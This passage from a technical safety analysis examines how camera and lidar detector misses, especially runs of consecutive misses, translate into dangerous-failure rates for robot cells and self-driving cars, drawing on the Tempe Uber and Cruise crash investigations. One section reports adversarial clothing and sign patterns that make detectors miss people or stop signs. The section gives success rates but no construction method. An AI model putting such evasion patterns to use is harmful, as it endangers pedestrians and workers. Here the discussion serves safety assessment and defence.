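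The misses happened too far from the sign to affect braking. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to brake. One of the patterns made YOLOv3 miss many distant signs, but the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m. The tracker was therefore already following the sign when the car reached the braking point.

The 71% figure was misleading because it averages nine distance bands, and YOLOv2 detected almost no signs beyond 20 m, altered or not. Averaging the results for unaltered signs in the same way gives a miss rate of about 66%, so the pattern added less than five percentage points. An "attack success rate" reported without the miss rate for unaltered objects can consist mostly of natural misses.

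Wang and colleagues then tested patterns designed for the distances that matter for braking, which made the car run the sign in about 70% of runs on average. With YOLOv5 at 35 mph, the violation rate rose from 0% to 100%. At 25 mph, however, the detector missed only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 m with the same pattern, and the car stopped every time. A short stretch of reliable detection at the right distance was enough to stop the car, just as a few detections inside the window are enough in the robot cell.

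In a repeat of the test with a pedestrian in the 2019 T-shirt, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and a redesigned shirt raised this to 82%. With YOLOv5 at 25 mph, the collision rate rose from 0% to 70%. This test had no comparison with ordinary clothes, so natural misses may account for some of the collisions, especially at higher speeds, where the car has to detect the pedestrian from farther away.

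All these rates depend on the assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame, because Wang and colleagues dropped detections at random within each distance band. If real misses came in long runs, the tracker would lose an object more often, but it would also have longer gaps between runs in which to find the object again, so the true rates could be higher or lower. Wang and colleagues also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, and they left tests on real and commercial vehicles to future work.

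### Why a deliberate miss has no hourly rate

For a natural miss, an engineer can watch a site for long enough and count. A deliberate miss adds a factor that no amount of watching a detector can supply:

dangerous failures per hour = approaches per hour × share of approaches with a pattern × P(missed approach, given the pattern)

The last factor can be estimated from tests. For Zhou and colleagues' outfit, 0.4 is a reasonable lower figure, because a detector that misses a person for 3 s also misses them in any 0.40 s window within that time. A rule that requires three detections would raise the factor, and for a more effective pattern it could be close to 1.

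The hourly failure rate depends heavily on the share of approaches made by people wearing a pattern, which none of the studies estimates. That share depends on who owns such clothes and why they wear them. If somebody wears the outfit into the example cell for one approach a year, the result is 0.4 failures in 10,000 hours, or 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is only PL a. To stay below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶, even without any other failures, there could be only one such approach every 40 years. Somebody who wore the outfit for a whole shift and approached the robot twice an hour would make as many approaches in a day as that limit allows in several centuries.

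### Counting patterns as a scenario

An engineer can treat people in patterned clothes as a separate kind of approach with an assumed frequency, like the one walker in a thousand who moves at 2.0 m/s. The method of Salay and colleagues for self-driving cars already includes a scenario probability that can represent this frequency.

The best argument for this treatment is that the wearer need not intend any harm, so an accident to them would be a safety failure like any other. Somebody might wear such clothes to avoid surveillance cameras and then cross a road or walk past a robot without thinking about it. Zhou and colleagues started from pictures of ordinary garments and meant their outfit to look natural, so a later owner might not know what it does.

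The line between deliberate and natural misses isn't sharp either. In the thermal test, clothes with a random pattern made the detector miss the person in 27% of indoor images, nearly four times the share for ordinary clothes, although nobody had chosen that pattern to hide the wearer. Misses caused by such clothes belong in the natural miss rate.

Leaving patterns out of the calculation has the same effect as assuming that they never appear. Readers can at least challenge an explicit assumption, such as one approach in 40 years. But an engineer has no data for choosing between one approach a year and one in 40 years, and the choice decides whether the cell reaches PL a or PL d. A low guess would improve the calculated rating without making anyone safer.

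### Leaving patterns to security

The alternative is to leave deliberate misses out of the hourly figure and handle them through security measures. A failure rate makes sense for events that continue in much the same way from year to year, but an attacker chooses the time, place and pattern, and can change all three. In the *AdvTiles* comparison, success ranged from 12.6% for the oldest patch to 86.2% for the newest pattern, so even the probability that a pattern causes a miss isn't constant.

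Safety engineers already treat software faults similarly, by setting requirements for development instead of assigning a PFH. Requirements for patterns that cause misses could include rules about clothing, control over who enters the area, and retesting with known patterns whenever the detector changes. IEC's 2026 draft for sensors that protect people moves in this direction by adding requirements on security vulnerabilities.

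A second sensor can help if it works on a different principle, but a thermal camera may not be enough, because attacks have reportedly succeeded against detectors that combine visible and thermal images. Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest checking the camera against a lidar, though they don't consider this a fundamental defence.

The weakness of this treatment is that a reader may mistake the hourly figure for the whole risk. A cell's PL d rating would hold only as long as nobody wears a pattern, and the figure doesn't show that condition. If the security measures fail or nobody is responsible for them, the risk appears in neither assessment.

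The better treatment depends on who controls the clothes. An employer can issue work clothes and restrict access to a robot cell, so it is reasonable to exclude patterns from the rate there if the documentation states this condition. A carmaker can't control what pedestrians wear, so a separate scenario is more appropriate on public roads. In either case, instead of guessing a frequency, the engineer can publish the highest one the safety target allows, such as one approach in 40 years for the example cell, and let the site's operator or the regulator judge whether it is realistic.

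## What do documented vehicle crashes show about unstable perception?

After a crash, investigators can sometimes recover the output of an automated vehicle's software from the last seconds before impact. One of the most detailed public records comes from Tempe, Arizona, where a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency.

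The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published two accounts of one crash. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash and its causes, and *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software worked. The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

### Class, goal and tracking history

Uber's software classified every object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other. The class usually came with a goal, an assumption about where such an object was heading. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. To predict a path, the software combined the goal with the object's tracking history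 (its earlier positions).

Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. Calculating speed and direction takes at least two positions, so the software could calculate neither for an object that had just changed class, however long the sensors had been following it.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
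| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Changes between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

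The radar first detected the woman when the car was about 107 m away. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Until 1.5 s before impact, every path it predicted for her stayed clear of the car.

The flicker in class explains only part of this, because a stable class would have helped only if it had also been correct. From 2.6 to 1.5 s, the class remained "bicycle", which gave the software time to build up a new history. The predicted path was still wrong because the software assigned bicycles the goal of riding along the lane. It had no goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed only while it continued to class them as a pedestrian.

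Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. The company then ran its own simulation, feeding the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It told the NTSB that this version would have classed the woman correctly 4.5 s before impact, at 88 m, and started braking more than 4 s before impact. The new version also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the lost history mattered by itself.

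### One second without braking

Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits, a car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 42 m to stop, and it covers that distance in 2.1 s at that speed. Ignoring processing time, the detection window therefore ran from 5.6 s to about 2.1 s before impact. This 3.5 s window is almost nine times as long as the slower walker's window in the example cell.

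The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 s before impact, when it placed the woman fully in the car's path and could no longer steer around her on the right as planned. It then withheld emergency braking for one second, a delay Uber called *action suppression*. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would take harder braking than the limits allowed, and it gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber introduced it because false alarms could have caused violent manoeuvres. The delay served the same purpose as a confirmation rule, but it used up time the car needed to stop.

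After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. But if avoiding a collision already requires more braking than the software permits, it is unlikely to require less a second later, unless the other person moves out of the way. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 s before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

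The car was about 22 m from her when the pause began. Tempe police found that it could brake at an average of 9 m/s² on that road. By a rough calculation, with a delay of 0.2 s before the brakes took effect, full braking from that point would have reduced the impact speed to about 24 km/h. If Uber had removed only the pause and kept its limit on how fast braking could increase, the car would still have hit her at more than 50 km/h. Uber later removed the pause and quadrupled that limit.

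### What a miss rate would have recorded

The miss rate for this approach depends on what counts as a miss. If any object reported in the woman's position counts as a detection, the software made few misses or none after it first detected her. With a miss rate that close to zero, the binomial formula would predict almost no failures in a 3.5 s window. If the software has to report a person, as benchmarks require, it missed her in every frame, so the miss lasted the whole window.

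Uber's car failed to stop although it had detected an object for more than five seconds. The outcome depended on the order in which the class labels were assigned, the goals attached to them and the rule for dropping tracking history. A per-frame miss rate includes none of these, so neither figure explains the crash. A car that tracked every object the same way regardless of class might have stopped in time even with a miss rate of 100% for people.

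The same thing could happen in the example cell. Suppose the detector finds something in all ten frames of the slower walker's window, but the label has a 0.1 probability of switching between "person" and "trolley" from one frame to the next. The tracker starts a new track at each change, and the robot stops once a track has lasted five frames. If the changes are independent, about 6% of approaches never have five consecutive frames with the same label. That is 0.6 dangerous failures per hour at ten approaches an hour, even though the detector never overlooks anyone. If the tracker kept its history when the label changed, the robot would stop every time.

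In their calculation for self-driving cars, Salay and colleagues defined the harmful pattern as a number of missed frames. For a system like Uber's, an engineer would also need to work out which sequences of labels are harmful and how often they occur. A robot that stops for any object on the floor avoids this problem, but it also stops for trolleys.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down toward the centre console. Her last glance down began 6 s before impact and ended about 1 s before it, so she was looking away for nearly the whole time the software was tracking the woman. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the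 crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency, and it attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were weak oversight by Arizona's transport department and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The classification problem appears among the findings, as a limitation that Uber should have expected and managed. Uber's operators had occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such cases.

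Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

An operator or a second braking system adds another factor to the conversion, the probability that the backup also fails. An operator who looks away a third of the time, at moments unrelated to the software's failures, would at best cut the crash rate to a third, but would not change the software's own rate of dangerous failures.

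### A pedestrian lost after another car hit her

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated the crash for Cruise, which included the analysis in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

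The taxi had classified and tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her, 2.9 s before the taxi did. Within a second of that first impact, classification and tracking became intermittent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reports that the taxi lost track of her 2.0 s before hitting her and last classified her correctly 0.3 s before. By then, the taxi was responding to "occupied space" in front of it, without identifying what occupied it. It sent its first braking command 0.25 s before impact and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph (about 30 km/h) when it hit her.

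According to Exponent, the taxi could have avoided hitting the woman only if it had started braking at least 0.78 s before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts the calculation but argues that the taxi had earlier signs of danger. The woman had stopped in a traffic lane, and 4.8 s before the taxi hit her, her predicted path and the Nissan's pointed to a collision. Exponent and Koopman disagree about when the detection window opened. The window was zero if it opened when she entered the taxi's lane, and 2.1 s if it opened when the Nissan hit her. The software lost track of her 0.9 s into the longer window.

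The dragging had a different cause. Just before impact, the front of the taxi blocked the lidar's view of everything except the woman's raised leg, so the software tracked her in the wrong place. The collision system classified the crash as her hitting the side of the taxi, which triggered a pullover instead of an emergency stop. A map error also contributed, because the taxi was already in the outermost lane but the software didn't treat this as a place to stop.

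Exponent found that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles as a pedestrian. A design that doesn't rely on exact classes is less vulnerable to flicker between them. It still needs the person's correct position, and in this case the software lost the person's track and then got their position wrong.

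The woman's lower legs remained visible to a side camera until the Cruise taxi stopped, 8.8 s after hitting her. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator. Somebody kneeling beside a robot that restarts automatically faces a similar danger.

### A hidden bus section and poor visibility

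A tracker can also cause a crash by filling a gap with a wrong prediction. On 23 March 2023, a Cruise taxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software had detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the software predicted that the front was still moving forward and the rear would follow. But the bus was slowing down, and the taxi braked too late.

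The fault was a wrong prediction. The software kept detecting the rear section, which the taxi hit, so counting its missed frames would not have revealed any danger. A gap bridged by a tracker is harmless only while the hidden object moves roughly as expected, a condition that earlier calculations left out.

Driver-assistance crashes in poor visibility look more like ordinary misses. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based system that requires a supervising driver. It lists nine incidents, one fatal, and raises concerns that the system doesn't detect when glare or airborne particles have impaired its cameras, or doesn't warn drivers in time. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

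These are misses and lost tracks, and they are probably tied to the scene, since glare from a low sun can last for many seconds. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the next stage of its investigation, in March 2026, but it has not reached a final finding. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to its detection of poor visibility might have affected three of the nine incidents.

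### Why a few crashes give no rate

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. The operator had passed the crash site 23.5 minutes earlier on her previous lap, so 50,000 laps would take roughly 20,000 hours. One death in 20,000 hours is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which falls in the PL a band. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour (PL c) to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour (worse than PL a).

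Even this wide range is misleading, because the calculation uses this route only because somebody died on it. Uber also tested on four other routes in the Tempe area and in four other cities, and adding those hours would lower the rate. The rate also leaves out dangerous failures that ended without a crash because an alert operator braked for someone whose path the software had predicted wrongly, and counting those would raise it. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, 33 of which involved another vehicle hitting the test car, but a list of collisions can't show how often operators prevented one.

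Miles driven before a software update provide no evidence about how often a fault introduced by that update causes a crash. IoT World Today's *GM's Cruise Recalls Self-Driving Taxis, Updates Software After Crash* reports that after the bus collision, Cruise's Kyle Vogt claimed nothing similar had happened in more than a million miles of driverless testing. But Cruise had introduced the faulty software only ten weeks before the collision.

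The Tesla investigation covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, but that count doesn't show how many hours drivers used the system in fog or glare. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes during part of the period.

Official crash causes don't provide a count of perception failures either. In a fatal crash in Philadelphia, a Ford in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles, and the NTSB listed the probable cause as the impaired and distracted driver's failure to respond. Sorting crashes by probable cause would put both this one and Tempe under driver error, although the Tempe software had misclassified a pedestrian for more than five seconds.

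To estimate a rate for the Tempe failure, an engineer would need to know how often people crossed in front of Uber's cars away from a crosswalk, and in what share of those crossings the software predicted the wrong path until it was too late to stop. The cars' cameras recorded continuously and Uber regularly reviewed parts of the footage, so the company could have started counting both before the crash.

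## How much does the hourly figure change when misses come in runs?

In the example cell, ten people an hour each spend ten frames in the detection window, and the detector misses them in a tenth of those frames, or ten frames an hour on average. This average is the same whether the misses fall one to a person or all on the same person, because averages add even when the events are related. Thumm and colleagues rely on this in their hourly formula.

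The per-frame miss rate determines the probability of missing a whole window only if misses are independent. A rule that needs one detection still stops the robot every time if the detector misses ten people once each, but not if it misses one person ten times in a row. Each missed approach takes ten missed frames, so ten missed frames an hour can cause at most one missed approach an hour. The miss rate alone therefore allows anything from zero to one dangerous failure per hour. The binomial formula, which assumes independence, gives 10⁻⁹, almost at the bottom of that range.

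### A model with memory

The simplest way to allow for runs is to let each frame depend on the one before it. Let p be the per-frame miss rate, and a the probability that another miss follows a miss. Then, for a window of n frames:

P(whole window missed) = p × a^(n − 1)

average run of misses = 1 ÷ (1 − a) frames

The detector misses the first of n frames with probability p and, after each miss, misses the next frame with probability a. If a equals p, the misses are independent. This model is a two-state Markov chain. Simulations already use it, for example in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, and Motro and Ghosh built a similar chain into their tracker.

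The table applies the formula to the slower walker, with a miss rate of 0.1, ten frames in the window and a rule that needs one detection.

| Probability that another miss follows a miss | Average run | Missed approaches | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 1.1 frames | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.2 | 1.25 frames | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.002 |
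| 0.8 | 5 frames | 0.0134 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 20 frames | 0.063 | 0.63 |
| 1 (full dependence) | whole approach | 0.1 | 1 |

When runs of misses average five frames, the robot fails to stop for somebody about once every seven and a half hours. If misses were independent, the same miss rate would give one such failure in a billion hours.

A little dependence between misses is enough to put the cell over the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The cell stays below the limit only if a is below about 0.215, which means an average run of less than 1.3 frames. Independent misses have an average run of 1.1 frames, so an engineer would need very good data to tell a run length of 1.1 from one of 1.3.

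In the formula, p is the miss rate in the first frame of the window. A benchmark miss rate is an average over all frames, and a person who has just stepped into view may be harder to detect. If the detector missed half of all people in that first frame, the 0.0134 in the table would rise to 0.067.

### Signs of runs in recorded human movements

Thumm and colleagues report figures that show how badly a calculation can fail when it assumes independence. Their system rejects camera images that look unlike its training data, and each prediction uses the last 50 images. They calculate that if the system rejected 5% of images and needed 50 good ones in a row, 92.3% of predictions would fail. This figure is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, which assumes that rejections are independent.

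In a test of the system on the public Human3.6M recordings, 12.6% of predictions had a rejected image among the last three, so the system must have rejected at least 4.2% of all images. If rejections were independent, at least 88% of predictions would have had one among the last 50. The measured share was 16.6%, so the rejected images must have come in long runs.

A rejected image isn't the same as a missed person, so these numbers don't give a value of *a* for a person detector. They do show that the assumption can err in either direction. It greatly overestimated how often 50 images contain at least one bad one, but the same runs would make it underestimate how often every image in a window is bad.

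### Stricter rules cost less than they seem to

Runs of misses also change how many missed approaches a confirmation rule adds. The next table compares missed approaches for independent misses and for runs that average five frames, both at a miss rate of 0.1.

| Detections required | 10 frames, independent | 10 frames, runs | 3 frames, independent | 3 frames, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.064 |
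| 2 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.031 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

If misses are independent, requiring three detections instead of one makes missed approaches 3,700 times as frequent for the slower walker. If misses come in runs, it makes them only 2.3 times as frequent, because an approach with fewer than three detections often has none. An engineer who needs the stricter rule to suppress false alarms then gives up little by choosing it.

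Runs of misses help in one case. The faster walker appears in only three frames, so a rule that requires three detections fails if the detector misses any of them. Runs concentrate the misses in fewer approaches, so the share of missed approaches falls from 27% to 14%.

### The stopped car with runs

To be cautious, Salay and colleagues counted any 14 misses in 55 frames as a crash. With independent frames and a miss rate of 6.7%, this gave a crash probability of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, far higher than the probability of 14 misses in a row.

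The model with memory gives a different answer. The probability of an unbroken run of at least 14 misses somewhere in 55 frames is at most

p × a¹³ × [1 + 41 × (1 − a)]

The 1 stands for a run already under way in the first frame, and the 41 for the later frames in which a run could begin and still last long enough. If runs average two frames, or 0.2 s at ten scans a second, the result is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is 15 times the supposedly cautious figure. If they average five frames, it is about 0.03. Counting scattered misses as crashes is therefore cautious only if the frames are independent.

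### Faster cameras and longer windows

An average run of five frames at 25 frames a second lasts 0.2 s. If runs still last 0.2 s on average at 50 frames a second, they cover ten frames, so *a* rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The slower walker now appears in 20 frames instead of ten, but the probability of missing them all is 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.0135, almost the same as before.

| Frames per second | Frames in the window | Missed approaches, runs averaging 0.2 s | Missed approaches, independent |
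|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 5 | 0.0130 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 25 | 10 | 0.0134 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50 | 20 | 0.0135 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 100 | 40 | 0.0135 | 10⁻⁴⁰ |

As the frame rate rises, the result approaches p × e^(−T/τ), where T is the length of the window and τ the persistence time, both in seconds. The frame rate matters only when frames are so far apart that a run of misses often ends between them.

The formula for independent misses appears in published safety metrics. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) gives the probability of a collision as (1 − P_d)^m, where P_d is the probability of detecting the person in one frame and m is the number of frames the system processes before it is too late to avoid the collision. It proposes using averages of this quantity to evaluate perception programs and as a goal for training them.

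A formula that treats misses as independent can favour the wrong detector. Suppose detector A misses 10% of frames at 25 frames a second, and a lighter detector B misses 30% at 50 frames a second. The formula gives the probability of missing a person for a whole approach as 10⁻¹⁰ for A and 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for B, so B looks almost three times as safe. If the misses of both detectors last 0.2 s on average, A misses 1.3% of approaches and B misses 4.1%.

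Extending the monitored floor from 2.0 m to 2.5 m gives the slower walker 17 frames and lowers the fraction of approaches missed from 0.0134 to 0.0028. To get below the PL d limit, the cell would need 63 frames, or about 2.5 s, which requires 5.4 m of monitored floor. The formula that assumes independent misses gives 10⁻¹⁰ with 2.0 m.

The 5.4 m figure is optimistic because it comes from a model in which a run that has lasted two seconds is as likely to end at the next frame as one that has lasted a single frame. Mao and colleagues found that some objects stay undetected for much longer than such a model predicts.

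### Runs with the same average length

Detectors with the same miss rate and the same average run of missed frames can still miss very different numbers of people. For example, this could happen with three detectors that each miss 10% of frames in runs that average five frames.

- Detector A produces runs of exactly five frames. It never misses anyone for ten frames, so it causes no missed approaches.
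- Detector B follows the model with memory and misses 1.3% of approaches.
- Detector C produces nine runs of a single frame for every run of 41 frames. It misses 6.4% of approaches.

The percentages come from a formula that works for runs of any length:

P(whole window missed) = p × (missed frames beyond the (n − 1)th in each run) ÷ (all missed frames)

For a ten-frame window, an engineer ignores the first nine frames of every run and adds up the rest. Ten of detector C's runs contain 50 missed frames in total. Only the run of 41 is longer than nine frames, and it leaves 32, so the result is 0.1 × 32 ÷ 50 = 0.064.

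The formula assumes that people arrive at moments unrelated to the runs, so it again leaves out any special difficulty in the first frames. Otherwise, it needs only a list of run lengths and no model. The long runs determine the result, but a short test may not contain any.

In the car-following simulations from *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, the length of the gaps in detection had a stronger effect than how often the car detected the vehicle ahead. Once the car detected that vehicle about 75% of the time, more frequent detection brought no further improvement.

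A second experiment, meant to reproduce the failure in the Tempe crash, shows that many brief interruptions can be the greater danger. The simulated car detected a crossing pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated them as a new object. As the probability of losing the track approached one half, the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and didn't brake. Short gaps are harmless only if the software keeps its record of the object across them.

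*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) added faults to a simulated car's perception and also found that the probability and persistence of the faults affect the risk of an accident. When 1% or 5% of the perception output was faulty, the odds of an accident didn't differ significantly from the odds without faults. At 50%, they were 8.5 times as high.

### One approach in 10,000

The model with memory treats everyone alike. A *mixture model* instead divides approaches into kinds and gives each its own miss rate:

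P(missed approach) = Σ (share of approaches of this kind) × P(missed approach, given this kind)

The cell's miss rate of about 10% is an average over two groups. The 30% of people who are largely hidden are missed in 27% of frames, and the rest are missed in 3%. If each person stays hidden or visible for all ten frames, and misses are otherwise independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.3 × 0.27¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.03¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷. That gives 6 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is PL b. Applying the 10% average to everyone gave 10⁻⁹, which is better than PL e requires.

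After one miss in this mixture, another follows 22% of the time. Using that 22% in the model with memory gives only 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ missed approaches, a fifth of the mixture's figure. The mixture's figure is higher because each further miss makes it more likely that the person is hidden, which raises the probability of another miss toward 27%. An engineer who measures only how often one miss follows another would therefore underestimate the danger.

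The most important kind of approach is one in which the detector never finds the person. Let q be the share of approaches with such a persistent miss:

P(missed approach) = q + (1 − q) × P(missed approach, given no persistent miss)

Suppose q is one in 10,000, and misses in all other approaches are independent. At ten approaches an hour, the cell has 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 1,000 hours. That is a million times the original 10⁻⁹ and a thousand times the PL d limit.

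The per-frame miss rate rises only from 0.1 to 0.10009. Even with 11 million independent test images, the random error in the measured rate would be as large as this increase.

The formula is the same whether the cause is natural or deliberate. An operator who always kneels in a place the camera covers badly could account for the whole 10⁻⁴. So could one approach in 4,000 by someone wearing the outfit tested by Zhou and colleagues, which hid its wearer throughout 40% of clips. For PL d, all such causes together must stay below one approach in ten million.

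Which remedy should come first depends on the other misses. If they come in runs averaging 0.2 s, they cause 134 times as many missed approaches as the persistent ones, so a longer window is worth using. With the 63-frame window, these runs would cause one missed approach in ten million approaches. Persistent misses that also lasted through the longer window would still cause one in 10,000, and only improving what the detector can find or adding a second sensor would reduce that rate.

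The average also doesn't show who is at risk. If the 10⁻⁴ comes entirely from one maintenance worker whom the detector never finds, everyone else in the cell is safe, but that worker is unprotected every time they enter.

Each model needs a different measurement. The rates in this table are for the slower walker and a rule that needs one detection.

| Assumption about misses | What has to be measured | Dangerous failures per hour |
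|---|---|---|
| Independent | Per-frame miss rate | 10⁻⁹ |
| Runs that end at a constant rate, averaging 0.2 s | Miss rate in the first frame, and persistence time | 0.13 |
| One approach in 10,000 missed throughout, otherwise independent | Share of approaches missed throughout | 10⁻³ |
| Every approach either wholly missed or wholly detected | Share of approaches missed | 1 |

### Counting missed frames as failures

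The opposite mistake is to count every missed frame as a separate failure. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, do this when they estimate how often an automated car would crash because of perception errors. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, where a failure is a collision.

They start from two types of error. One makes a situation look more dangerous than it is, such as a false alarm, and the other makes it look less dangerous, such as a missed vehicle. An error is relevant to safety only if it changes the car's decision to brake. It is severe if the resulting collision could cause severe or fatal injuries. A collision also requires a dangerous traffic situation, since missing a vehicle that is pulling away has no consequences. This gives the chain:

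collisions per hour = severe perception errors per hour × share of dangerous situations

The motorway analysis covers only missed vehicles. It leaves out false alarms because, in its traffic data, a false alarm would have to last more than a second to have noticeable consequences. It doesn't apply this reasoning about duration to misses.

The share of dangerous situations comes from HighD, 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. Oboril and colleagues count a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking or would be hit in less than five seconds. They calculate the share for three speed ranges and weight each by how often cars drive at those speeds:

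| Speed | Share of driving | Share of dangerous situations |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 |

The weighted sum is 0.199, so about a fifth of severe misses could lead to a collision. At one point the paper prints 0.176, the value for the middle speed range, but its next statement gives 19.9%.

Oboril and colleagues ran a detector called PointPillars on the Lyft dataset, which contains 25,200 lidar frames recorded over 1.4 hours, or five a second. They assumed the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead is standing still and the car drives at the speed limit, and found three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total.

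Dividing 17 missed frames by 1.4 hours gives 12.1 misses per hour. The paper misprints this as 12.1 errors per *second* (17 misses in 5,040 seconds is 0.0034 per second), but its final result uses the right unit. Multiplying 12.1 by 0.199 gives 2.4 collisions per hour, so the time between failures is about 0.4 hours (1,523 seconds in the paper).

But the 17 frames belong to three events, and each event can cause at most one collision. Three events in 1.4 hours is 2.1 per hour. Multiplying by 0.199 gives 0.43 collisions per hour, or one every 2.3 hours. The two results differ by a factor of 5.7, the average number of frames per event.

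Both figures are far from the 130,000 hours between severe accidents that Oboril and colleagues calculate for human drivers on German motorways. They chose a simple academic detector, which finds around 90% of objects, to illustrate the method, and expect a real car with several sensors to do far better. For such a car, a factor of 5.7 could decide whether it meets its target. They calculate that a target of one collision per million hours allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour. To stay within that limit, a manufacturer who counts frames would need a detector with several times fewer events than a manufacturer who counts events.

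### How long an error lasts

Oboril and colleagues treat every frame as an entirely new situation, which they acknowledge is a weakness. In their example, a detector that misses an object for 500 consecutive frames out of 1,000 has an error rate of 0.5, and so does a detector with 100 misses of five frames each. They say the difference is significant in practice, and they plan to include the duration of errors in a later version.

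Counting events would also mislead in their example. It would make the second detector look 100 times worse than the first, although the tracker in the stopped-car calculation would bridge every five-frame miss and lose the object only during the long one. The right count is the number of runs long enough to make the system fail, and that length depends on the tracker, the speed and the distance.

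The recount also depends on how long each of the three events lasted, which Oboril and colleagues don't give. If one lasted 15 frames, or three seconds, and the other two a single frame each, perhaps only the long one could have caused a crash. The time between failures would then be about 7 hours. Even if all three count, they are so few that the 95% confidence interval for the time between failures runs from about 0.8 to 11 hours.

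Another assumption of independence has the opposite effect. Oboril and colleagues multiply the miss rate by the share of dangerous situations as if they were independent. A severe miss can happen only when there is a vehicle close ahead, and most dangerous situations also require one, so the calculation partly counts the vehicle's presence twice. If every severe miss happened in a dangerous situation, the share would be 1 instead of 0.199, and three events in 1.4 hours would mean a collision every 0.47 hours. The published figure of 0.4 hours could be close to correct by accident.

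### Too high or too low

Counting missed frames overstates the rate of dangerous failures when several missed frames belong to one failure or when some do no harm. In the example cell with runs of five frames, there are ten missed frames an hour but 0.13 missed approaches, so the frame count is about 75 times too high. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023), a guide to scoring detectors for automated driving, notes that a test might deliberately ignore a single missed frame in the middle of a track if that frame is provably irrelevant to the driving task.

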